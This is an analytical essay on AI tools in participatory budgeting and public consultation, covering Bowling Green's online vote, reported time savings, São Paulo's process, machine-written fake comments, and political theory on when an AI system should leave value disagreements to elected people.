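Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the public report of the results, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas. The average idea received about 263 votes, equivalent to 3% of the participants. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that 2,370 ideas won at least 80% agreement. For an idea with the average number of votes, 80% agreement would mean that about 210 people agreed.

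That is still an impressive amount of agreement, but it came easily because the ideas had no prices attached. A resident could support new museums, better roads and a rail service without choosing which to pay for first. A council dividing a budget would have learned little about priorities, because 60% of the ideas were above the 80% line. Most disagreements in participatory budgeting begin when choosing one popular project rules out another.

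Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reported during the final week that organisers had not collected demographic information, so they couldn't tell who was missing. They tried to reach immigrants, rural residents and people of different incomes, but without that information nobody can measure whether they succeeded or reweight the votes, even cautiously.

The results went into Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). Community leaders also identified priorities and recommended projects for the plan. It is not a budget, and tracing a project back to the online vote would be difficult. For example, redeveloping the riverfront won over 80% support, and Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, told the local paper that the consensus on such ideas was "gratifying" (Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*). If the county redevelops the riverfront, the vote may have helped, or officials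 may have already wanted to do it.

### What the time savings measure

Saving time is the best-supported benefit of these tools, though most of the figures come from organisations with a stake in the tools. The UK housing ministry (MHCLG) describes a pilot of PlanAI, a tool for analysing comments on local planning, in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* gives the time-saving figure for Bowling Green. Council staff in Cambridge, England, estimated the time saved there with Insights, a tool from the company Go Vocal.

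| Tool | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| CAT | 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation |
| Insights, Cambridge (England) | about half the time for analysing comments |
| PlanAI | analysis cut from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes |
| Sensemaker, Bowling Green | 28 days of work |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. In the water review, checking took eleven times as long as the sorting, so a figure that leaves out checking can exaggerate the saving enormously. National totals can also change in the retelling. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a UK government page, gives £20 million as roughly what the government spends on analysing consultations each year, and says Consult could reduce it. The OECD chapter reports the whole £20 million as a saving. It also gives the time saved as 75,000 hours, whereas the government's announcement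 says 75,000 days. (Days are more plausible, since £20 million for 75,000 hours would be £267 an hour.)

Even a large and accurate saving doesn't show that a tool represented people well. The evaluations of Consult and CAT compared the software with officials and researchers. Unlike the laboratory tests of summaries, they didn't measure whether respondents thought the themes captured what they had meant. Google Cloud reports that 83% of residents surveyed expected the Bowling Green report to lead to a better plan, but a resident could expect that without knowing that the report had left out her idea.

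Time savings could still improve representation indirectly. If a city uses the saved hours to visit neighbourhoods that nobody has heard from, it will learn more than it would from a better summary of the usual participants' views. Residents gain little if the city cuts staff instead.

### São Paulo and other cases closer to budgeting

São Paulo's participatory budget shows where AI might help and where it probably wouldn't. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (Sousa, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines possible uses of AI there, not an existing system. The city sets aside R$10 million for each of its 32 districts. Residents submit proposals, elected local councils choose 15 per district, officials check whether they are feasible, and the public then holds a non-binding vote.

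Votes fell from 43,000 in 2021 to 6,070 in 2025, when there was one vote for every R$53,000 in the fund. Sousa and colleagues suggest using AI to predict where participation will be low and to send people reminders on WhatsApp. They say residents of wealthier central areas participate more, yet they report an average of 320 votes in outlying districts and 85 in central ones. Differences in district population may explain this, but the city would need to check before using a model to decide whom to contact.

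Distrust may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of reminders. Official records for 2024 listed 89% of maintenance works as carried out, but inspectors who visited the sites could confirm only 37%. An AI system that summarised the city's database would report 89%. Sousa and colleagues also propose having AI compare location-tagged before-and-after photographs of the sites, sent in by inspectors or residents. This would be more useful because the photographs provide evidence that the database lacks. In Porto Alegre, residents checked the works using a printed booklet.

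São Paulo also lets the local councils appeal when officials reject a proposal. In 2025 the councils filed 217 appeals, and 18% succeeded. But 73% of the appeals came from areas with better-organised councils, and the office in charge had only seven staff. An LLM could help less organised councils write appeals. It could also help officials answer them, but the councils would then need some assurance that a person had considered their arguments.

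Other participation programmes use AI mainly to widen access. Brasil Participativo, the Brazilian federal government's participation website, has an AI avatar that translates its text into sign language. New York's Civic Engagement Commission, which runs the city's participatory budget, uses Google's automatic translation on its website. Neither tool ranks proposals, and residents who know both languages can spot a bad translation. However, most of New York's budget voters use paper, which limits the benefit of translating the website.

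In 2021, Madrid tried something closer to shortlisting. According to the OECD chapter, an experiment on the city's participation website recommended proposals to users, grouped people with similar interests and summarised comments. It reduced information overload, but the summaries needed more work. Recommendations influence which proposals people see, so they could affect which ones succeed on a website that counts support.

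### Help with writing a proposal

Many proposals in São Paulo, such as "improve healthcare", are too vague to assess. Officials reject others because they conflict with existing plans that residents had no easy way to find. Better-educated residents are more likely to know what a proposal needs, so a drafting assistant could make the process fairer.

*Supporting Scalable e-Participation through LLM-Assisted Proposal Writing and Summarisation* (Domingues, Neto and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of concept that turns informal ideas into proposals that meet a programme's rules. On real participatory budgeting data, the model highlighted in the paper scored 0.92, and its output contained no invented content. This is promising, but a test on existing data can't show whether residents would recognise the result as their own idea, or whether people who had never proposed anything would start.

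Rewording a proposal can change its meaning even if nothing is invented. When São Paulo's officials translate winning proposals into budget language, "build daycare center" becomes "expansion of daycare network", which the city could satisfy by adding places at a centre on the other side of the district. An AI assistant could easily make the same kind of change earlier, while helping a resident draft her proposal. It should keep her original words next to the formal version and ask her to approve both.

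Checking a proposal's eligibility while someone is still writing it also carries a risk. Cambridge, Massachusetts, would reject a proposal to remove bike lanes, but its delegates must record why an idea didn't reach the ballot. If a chatbot told the proposer that the idea was ineligible, she might never submit it, and the city would have no record that anyone had wanted it. A city could avoid this by letting people submit the proposal anyway, with the warning attached.

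AI makes proposals easier to write, so residents will submit more of them. If the number doubled, Cambridge's committees would have just over a minute of meeting time for each one, and polished text would make weak ideas harder to spot quickly. The city would then be tempted to use AI for the first round of screening, so a tool meant to help residents speak could lead to fewer people reading what they wrote. Helping more residents take part is probably worthwhile, but only if the city plans for the extra reading. It could ask for a short form instead of an essay and help people with similar ideas combine them before submission.

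### Comments without authors

Real people sent the campaign responses to the water review, but software can now produce comments from people who don't exist or who never agreed to send one. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Fairly simple automation produced those comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments to a US government consultation on a state health programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he tested could tell them from human ones no better than by guessing. He told the government and withdrew them.

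AI-written fake contributions add a way to capture participatory budgeting without organising any real people. A programme that checks voters' identities is fairly safe at the final vote, but Cambridge's delegates may treat an idea as more popular when more people propose it, so fake proposals could mislead them. An AI summary that reports the view of "most comments" has the same weakness. The OECD chapter treats fake contributions mainly as a problem for automated moderation, but a detector that looks for machine-like prose would also flag residents who used the city's own drafting assistant.

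Separating arguments from head counts is safer. A comment about the disabled bays on Mill Street deserves an answer whether a person or an AI wrote it, because someone can check the bays. But if a city is told that 400 residents object, it needs to know that they are 400 real people who live there. São Paulo asks participants for a name, address and identity number, which makes such a claim easier to check but could deter immigrants who are afraid to give their details to a government. A city could accept comments from anyone, count only verified residents, and let community groups or libraries confirm that someone lives locally without passing on their name.

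## Arguments about when AI should leave a value disagreement open

Even if every comment comes from a real resident and an AI system summarises them all accurately, residents may still disagree about whether need should count for more than population, or whether a street should serve buses or cars. Political theorists have argued for decades about how a democracy should handle such disagreements. Their arguments give reasons for an AI system to recommend an answer in some cases and defer in others, though they can't show what works in practice.

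### How much agreement does a decision need?

Some supporters of deliberation set a very high standard for legitimacy. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who holds that an outcome is legitimate only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Habermas similarly holds that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it after discussion. This view is appealing because it implies that people who agree with a decision remain free while obeying it.

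A budget can rarely meet this standard, and Habermas doesn't expect it to. Mouffe (2000) notes in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* that Habermas accepts compromise as the only way to resolve some conflicts between groups over who gets what.

Dryzek and Niemeyer think a more modest agreement, which they call *meta-consensus*, is often enough. People can still disagree about the choice if they accept that the other side's values are legitimate, that its factual beliefs are credible, and that everyone is arguing about the same options.

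Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. Some people wanted to keep the road open because they put the local community first and believed the road helped it. Others wanted to close the road because they put the environment first and believed the road harmed it. A third group also put the environment first but wanted to keep the road because they believed tourism would make more people care about the forest. A vote would have put the two environmental groups on opposite sides, although they disagreed mainly about the road's effects.

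A citizens' jury of twelve people considered five options for a road. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. The jurors still disagreed, but they had come to see the real choice as whether to close the road or keep it open in any form. That left less room for manipulation, since nobody could change the result by adding another type of road surface to the options.

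Meta-consensus is sometimes possible between people who are much further apart. In Colorado, 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, met regularly to advise the state on HIV prevention. Neither side changed its values, but they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views. Their recommendations included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians disliked. However, reaching agreement took a mediator and many meetings, and the Christians still opposed legal protection for gay people.

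An AI summariser could help people reach this kind of agreement by sorting a dispute into values, beliefs and preferred options instead of only counting how many people are on each side. But someone has to decide which values are legitimate and which beliefs are credible. Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that every meta-consensus excludes something, and that politicians can manipulate it. An LLM that silently left out beliefs it classed as not credible would give whoever controlled it the same opportunity for manipulation.

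People can also agree on a decision while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Sunstein (1994) argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that judges do this constantly. One person may want to protect endangered species because nature matters in itself, and another because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling which reason is right. Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. He adds in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular, which saves time and lets them avoid attacking each other's deepest commitments. His argument is mainly about courts, however, and Dryzek and Niemeyer object that it offers no general principles for political debate.

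Sunstein also describes the reverse, where people agree on an abstraction but not on what it means. Legislators may require regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave others to work out the details. An LLM searching for common ground could easily produce this kind of agreement, for example on "a safe and fair city", and leave the real choice to whoever turns the phrase into budget figures.

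### When the disagreement remains

Mouffe rejects the ideal of a rational consensus because she thinks some conflicts over values have no rational solution, and any consensus is a temporary result of power that leaves someone out. She argues that democratic politics should aim to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. In her view, too much emphasis on consensus makes people apathetic, or pushes their anger into conflicts that democratic institutions can't manage.

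Mouffe's most useful point for AI is that ending a debate always excludes other possibilities, and nobody should appeal to general rules to avoid responsibility for that. A mayor who said "the model chose the budget" would be avoiding responsibility in this way. But her theory is less helpful on the day the budget is due, when somebody has to end the debate.

Waldron argues in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* that when people disagree and need a common decision, everyone has a right to take part in making it on equal terms. He bases this right on respect for people's ability to think responsibly about how their own interests relate to those of others. On this view, outvoting someone is compatible with respecting her, as long as her vote counted the same as everyone else's.

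Waldron thinks there are limits to what a majority may impose, and that voters need free speech and freedom of association. He also discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that someone can hardly be expected to accept majority decisions if the community doesn't take her interests seriously. Dworkin concedes that letting unelected experts overrule a legislature would mean some loss of self-government, even if they always improved its laws. The same would be true of letting a model overrule a council, even if the model always divided the money better.

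Disagreement alone isn't enough reason to stay neutral, though. In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2002) rejects the argument, which he attributes to Waldron, that mere disagreement obliges a democratic government to be neutral. Almost every line of a budget has an opponent, so an AI system that deferred whenever anyone disagreed would be almost useless.

### Should AI take part in the decision?

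Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that LLMs should stay out of formal decisions. They say a procedure for reconciling competing interests and values must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote can meet this standard if a constitution protects basic rights and persistent minorities. People who lose the vote can see how they lost. If an LLM writes the outcome, nobody can inspect how it reached that outcome, another run might give a different answer, and someone may have tampered with the input. Lazar and Manuali ask what reason the losing side would have to accept the outcome.

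Winterthur's committee members mostly accepted a method that some of them didn't fully understand, so people on the losing side may accept more than this argument suggests. But Lazar and Manuali ask whether people have good reason to accept a result, which a satisfaction survey can't establish. Their objection is weaker against a system that only runs a published calculation, such as Equal Shares, because anyone can repeat the count, even if an LLM wrote the code. The objection would still apply to any judgement the LLM made, such as a decision to merge two projects before the count.

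Lazar and Manuali also consider the case for AI representatives. Politicians often represent their voters poorly, and a model might follow one person's preferences more faithfully. Citizens could then directly influence many decisions with no more effort than they make now. Lazar and Manuali think the experiment is worth running, but they have doubts that would remain even if the models predicted people's preferences perfectly. Somebody would still have to choose a rule for combining the representatives' votes, so the losers would be no better off. Citizens also wouldn't meet their opponents, and might never change their minds or come up with a new proposal.

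AI representatives might therefore measure a value disagreement more precisely, but they couldn't settle it. People may also find it hard to tell a good representative from a bad one. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which letting people delegate their votes to other people did worse than having everyone vote or letting people abstain. Participants struggled to judge who would make a good delegate, and judging a model might be even harder.

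Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between discovering consensus and generating it. A system discovers consensus when it points out that two opposing groups have endorsed the same statement. It generates consensus when it writes a new statement for them, as the Habermas Machine does. Enríquez and colleagues think generating consensus risks replacing people's own deliberation. Lazar and Manuali doubt that such statements are needed, since political proposals are rarely in short supply.

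That seems too pessimistic for local budgets. A supporter of the Mill Street playground might never have thought of keeping the disabled bays, so it would be useful for a system to suggest it. The danger is that officials treat the suggestion as an agreement before anyone has agreed to it.

### Five conditions for deferring

None of these writers lists the conditions under which an AI system should defer. The five conditions discussed here are inferred from their arguments, and nobody has tested them in a city.

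A system should leave a value disagreement open if nobody with authority over the money has asked it to choose. This follows from the right to take part that Waldron defends and from Mouffe's point about responsibility. An official who asks for a summary of comments hasn't asked the system to set a budget, and can't give it a power that belongs to the council. Even the council's permission isn't always enough, because councillors might use a model to avoid blame for an unpopular cut.

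The system should also defer if *one side could suffer a loss that is grave or hard to reverse*. Dworkin's argument supports this, since people have little reason to accept a city's decisions if it ignores their most basic interests. If the Mill Street car park has the only disabled bays near the clinic, 70 votes for a playground don't settle whether patients should lose them. Delay can also be harmful, so if a flood wall is failing, the system should recommend a temporary repair that keeps the options open and leave the permanent choice to people.

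Lack of authority or a grave loss is enough on its own. The remaining conditions depend more on the circumstances.

*The result may change under another reasonable rule or set of weights.* For the ten voters sharing 100,000, C wins under Equal Shares and D wins under the greedy rule. A supporter of the losing project could fairly ask why the system didn't use the other rule. The system would have a good answer if the council had chosen the rule before anyone voted. Otherwise, it should defer on the part of the budget that depends on the choice of rule or weights.

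Taken literally, this condition would make almost any result look doubtful, because an analyst who tries enough rules will probably find one that changes the result. The council should therefore list the rules and weights it considers reasonable before it sees any results. Its members need to agree only on which ones are legitimate, the kind of agreement Dryzek and Niemeyer describe, and not on which one is best.

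*Affected people may be missing.* The case for majority voting depends on everyone having a fair chance to take part. But turnout is so low in most cities that applying this condition strictly would block every decision. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 adults vote, and 700 of them prefer a library to a sports hall. The sports hall would be the more popular choice overall if slightly over 52% of the 9,000 who didn't vote preferred it.

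The condition makes more sense when a particular group had less chance to vote and probably wants something different. One example is the residents of South, whose only polling station was at a bus depot. Even then, deferring to officials won't help much if they haven't spoken to those residents either. The system should recommend asking the residents first.

*The options may be impossible to combine*, like a bus lane and parking on the same street. This rules out the easiest way to give both sides something, but that alone isn't a reason for an AI system to leave the decision to people. The system can reasonably recommend the bus lane if 95 of 100 residents want it, everyone had a fair chance to vote, and the other five can park round the corner. But if the vote is 52 to 48 and giving two districts equal weight would reverse the result, the losing side gets nothing because of how the votes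 were weighted, and people should choose the weights.

### When a recommendation is proper

Deferring to people takes up their time, so an AI system shouldn't do it unnecessarily. Cambridge's volunteers, for example, can't debate first principles for every idea they receive.

It is proper for an AI system to make a recommendation when people with authority have already chosen the rule and the weights, and the system only has to apply them. Porto Alegre's formula gave Extremo Sul 1,985 metres of paving. A computer could have calculated that figure using only value judgements the council had already made.

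Questions of fact can also have a single answer, as long as someone can check it. A system can recommend merging two identical proposals or rejecting a cost estimate that leaves out labour. It can also recommend an option that people support for different reasons. If some residents want trees on a street for shade and others want them for the birds, nobody has to settle which matters more before planting them. When the stakes are low and the city can easily undo the decision, a council may reasonably prefer a quick recommendation to a long discussion.

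A system that defers can still give conditional advice, such as which of two roads ranks first if need counts twice as much as population, and which ranks first if need and population count equally.

### A million from police overtime to youth work

A fictional city shows how these conditions work together. It spends 5 million a year on police overtime, and some residents want to move 1 million of that to youth work. A smaller proposal would move 400,000, enough to keep the existing youth centres open in the evenings. The full million would also open a new centre in Dockside, where half of the city's population lives, with the other half in Hillside.

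Some of the disagreement is about facts. Overtime costs 50 an hour, so 1 million buys 20,000 hours. Nobody knows how much emergency response would slow without those hours, or how much violence the youth work would prevent. The police could compare response times between months with more overtime and months with less, although those months may differ in other ways.

Some of the disagreement is about interests. Police officers would lose pay and youth charities would gain grants. Hillside's shopkeepers want patrols, and many Dockside parents want somewhere for their children to go. The city could bargain over some of this, for example by asking the organisers of large events to pay for more of the policing at their events.

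The value disagreement would remain even with perfect information. Suppose everyone accepted that moving the full million would add a minute to the average emergency response and give 600 young people somewhere to go each week. Even someone with no connection to either district or service would still have to decide how much the slower response matters compared with the places for young people.

A vote alone wouldn't distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. As with the Bloomfield Track, two residents who both put safety first may vote differently on a youth centre because only one believes that youth work prevents crime. Better evidence might bring them to agree, but it might not move a neighbour who thinks young people deserve the centre whether or not it reduces crime.

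The city holds an advisory vote with 700 voters from Hillside and 300 from Dockside. Counting the districts equally gives each Hillside vote a weight of 0.71 and each Dockside vote a weight of 1.67.

| Amount to move | Hillside votes | Dockside votes | Share of votes cast | Share with districts equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 280 | 30 | 31% | 25% |
| 400,000 | 290 | 60 | 35% | 31% |
| 1 million | 130 | 210 | 34% | 44% |

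Voters also list a second choice on the ballot. Among the 350 whose first choice is to move 400,000, 100 would next choose to move the full million (70 in Hillside and 30 in Dockside), and the other 250 would next choose to move nothing. Everyone else's second choice is to move 400,000. The system then applies four rules.

| Rule | Votes as cast | Districts equal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to the full million | Nothing (44% yes) | 1 million (54% yes) |
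| Most first choices | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Head-to-head votes between options | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Proportional split, using phantom votes | 400,000 | 443,000 |

Although 69% of voters want to move at least 400,000, a yes-or-no vote on the original proposal would move nothing, so whoever writes the question could decide the outcome. The middle option wins both head-to-head votes, by 690 to 310 against moving nothing and by 660 to 340 against moving everything. Dryzek and Niemeyer explain that such a winner is more likely when people agree on what the dispute is about, in this case how much money to move.

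Moving 400,000 looks like a natural recommendation. If the council had chosen head-to-head voting in advance and promised to follow the result, the system should simply report that this option had won. But this council asked only for an analysis, and it considers all four rules reasonable. The answers range from nothing to the full million. Slower emergency response could cost someone their life, and so could a lack of youth work. Dockside cast only 30% of the votes, and nobody under 16 could vote, although the money is meant for young people. The city can share out the money, which helps, but the new centre can't open on half its funding. So the system should defer, with a report like this:

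> The council must decide how much of the 1 million for police overtime to move to youth work. Of 1,000 voters, 310 wanted to move nothing, 350 wanted to move 400,000 and 340 wanted to move all of it. Dockside, one of the two districts, has half the population but cast 30% of the votes, and nobody under 16 could vote. Moving 400,000 beats each alternative in a head-to-head vote, whether or not the districts count equally. A yes-or-no vote on the full million would fail on the votes as cast, but pass if the districts counted equally. Nobody has measured how much emergency response would slow or how much violence the youth work would prevent. Better estimates would help, but the council would still have to decide how much response times matter compared with places for young people, and whether the districts should count equally. If it does not act by 1 March, none of the money will move.

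The police and the youth service should check the facts in a draft but should not be able to remove an option. The final report should go to every councillor and the public at the same time, so that neither the mayor nor the police chief can decide who sees it. Opponents and supporters of the proposal should both look for bias. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a chatbot that disagreed with them was biased and an equally biased one that agreed with them was not. A councillor who already wants to cut overtime might not notice that a report is biased towards her view.

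The list of options can also narrow the debate. Waldron complains that Americans have to discuss capital punishment through the phrase "cruel and unusual punishment", while people elsewhere can discuss dangers such as executing the innocent directly. If the councillors discuss only the three amounts, they may never ask whether the money for youth work could come from something other than policing. Anyone should be able to add an option before the council decides.

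### Objections to deferring

The police keep the million while the council argues, so deferring favours whoever benefits from the current budget. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who said the commission that wrote American sentencing guidelines had to rely on past sentences instead of working out a rational scale, because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. But past sentences also reflected views about which crimes were worse, so relying on them wasn't neutral.

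A system can reduce this bias by presenting the current budget as one option among several, with its own drawbacks, and by stating what will happen if nobody decides. The council could also move 400,000 for one year and measure response times before deciding on the rest. None of this helps if councillors are happy to let the deadline pass, although residents would at least know that the councillors had done so.

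An AI that defers on a value disagreement can also return power to people who have abused it, like the Porto Alegre politicians who once traded paving for votes. The city's points formula took away some of their discretion. But elected residents had voted on the formula's weights, so the city had moved the value judgement to those residents rather than to a machine.

A partial answer may be to choose carefully whom the system defers to. A residents' council or an assembly chosen by lot may be a better choice than the official who bought the software, if the city has given it authority over the money. Where officials have captured every body with authority, deferring to any of them will do little good. Letting the model choose is unlikely to be better, because the same officials would probably write its instructions.

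The most serious worry is that leaving a value disagreement open could deny a majority its decision. Nearly every vote involves some value disagreement, and voting is how people settle it for the time being. If an AI system treated the question as open again after each vote, the losers would have a permanent veto, and people who took part on equal terms could rightly object.

The conditions for deferring should therefore limit what the system chooses, not what voters may decide. If a city has promised to follow a vote, the system should report the winner under the rule the city announced, even if another rule would have produced a different winner. Before the ballot, it should raise conflicts like the one between Seattle's two promises, so that voters can take them into account. If a grave loss comes to light only after the vote, the system should report that too. The council may then have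 to overrule the voters, but it should do so openly and present the decision as its own.
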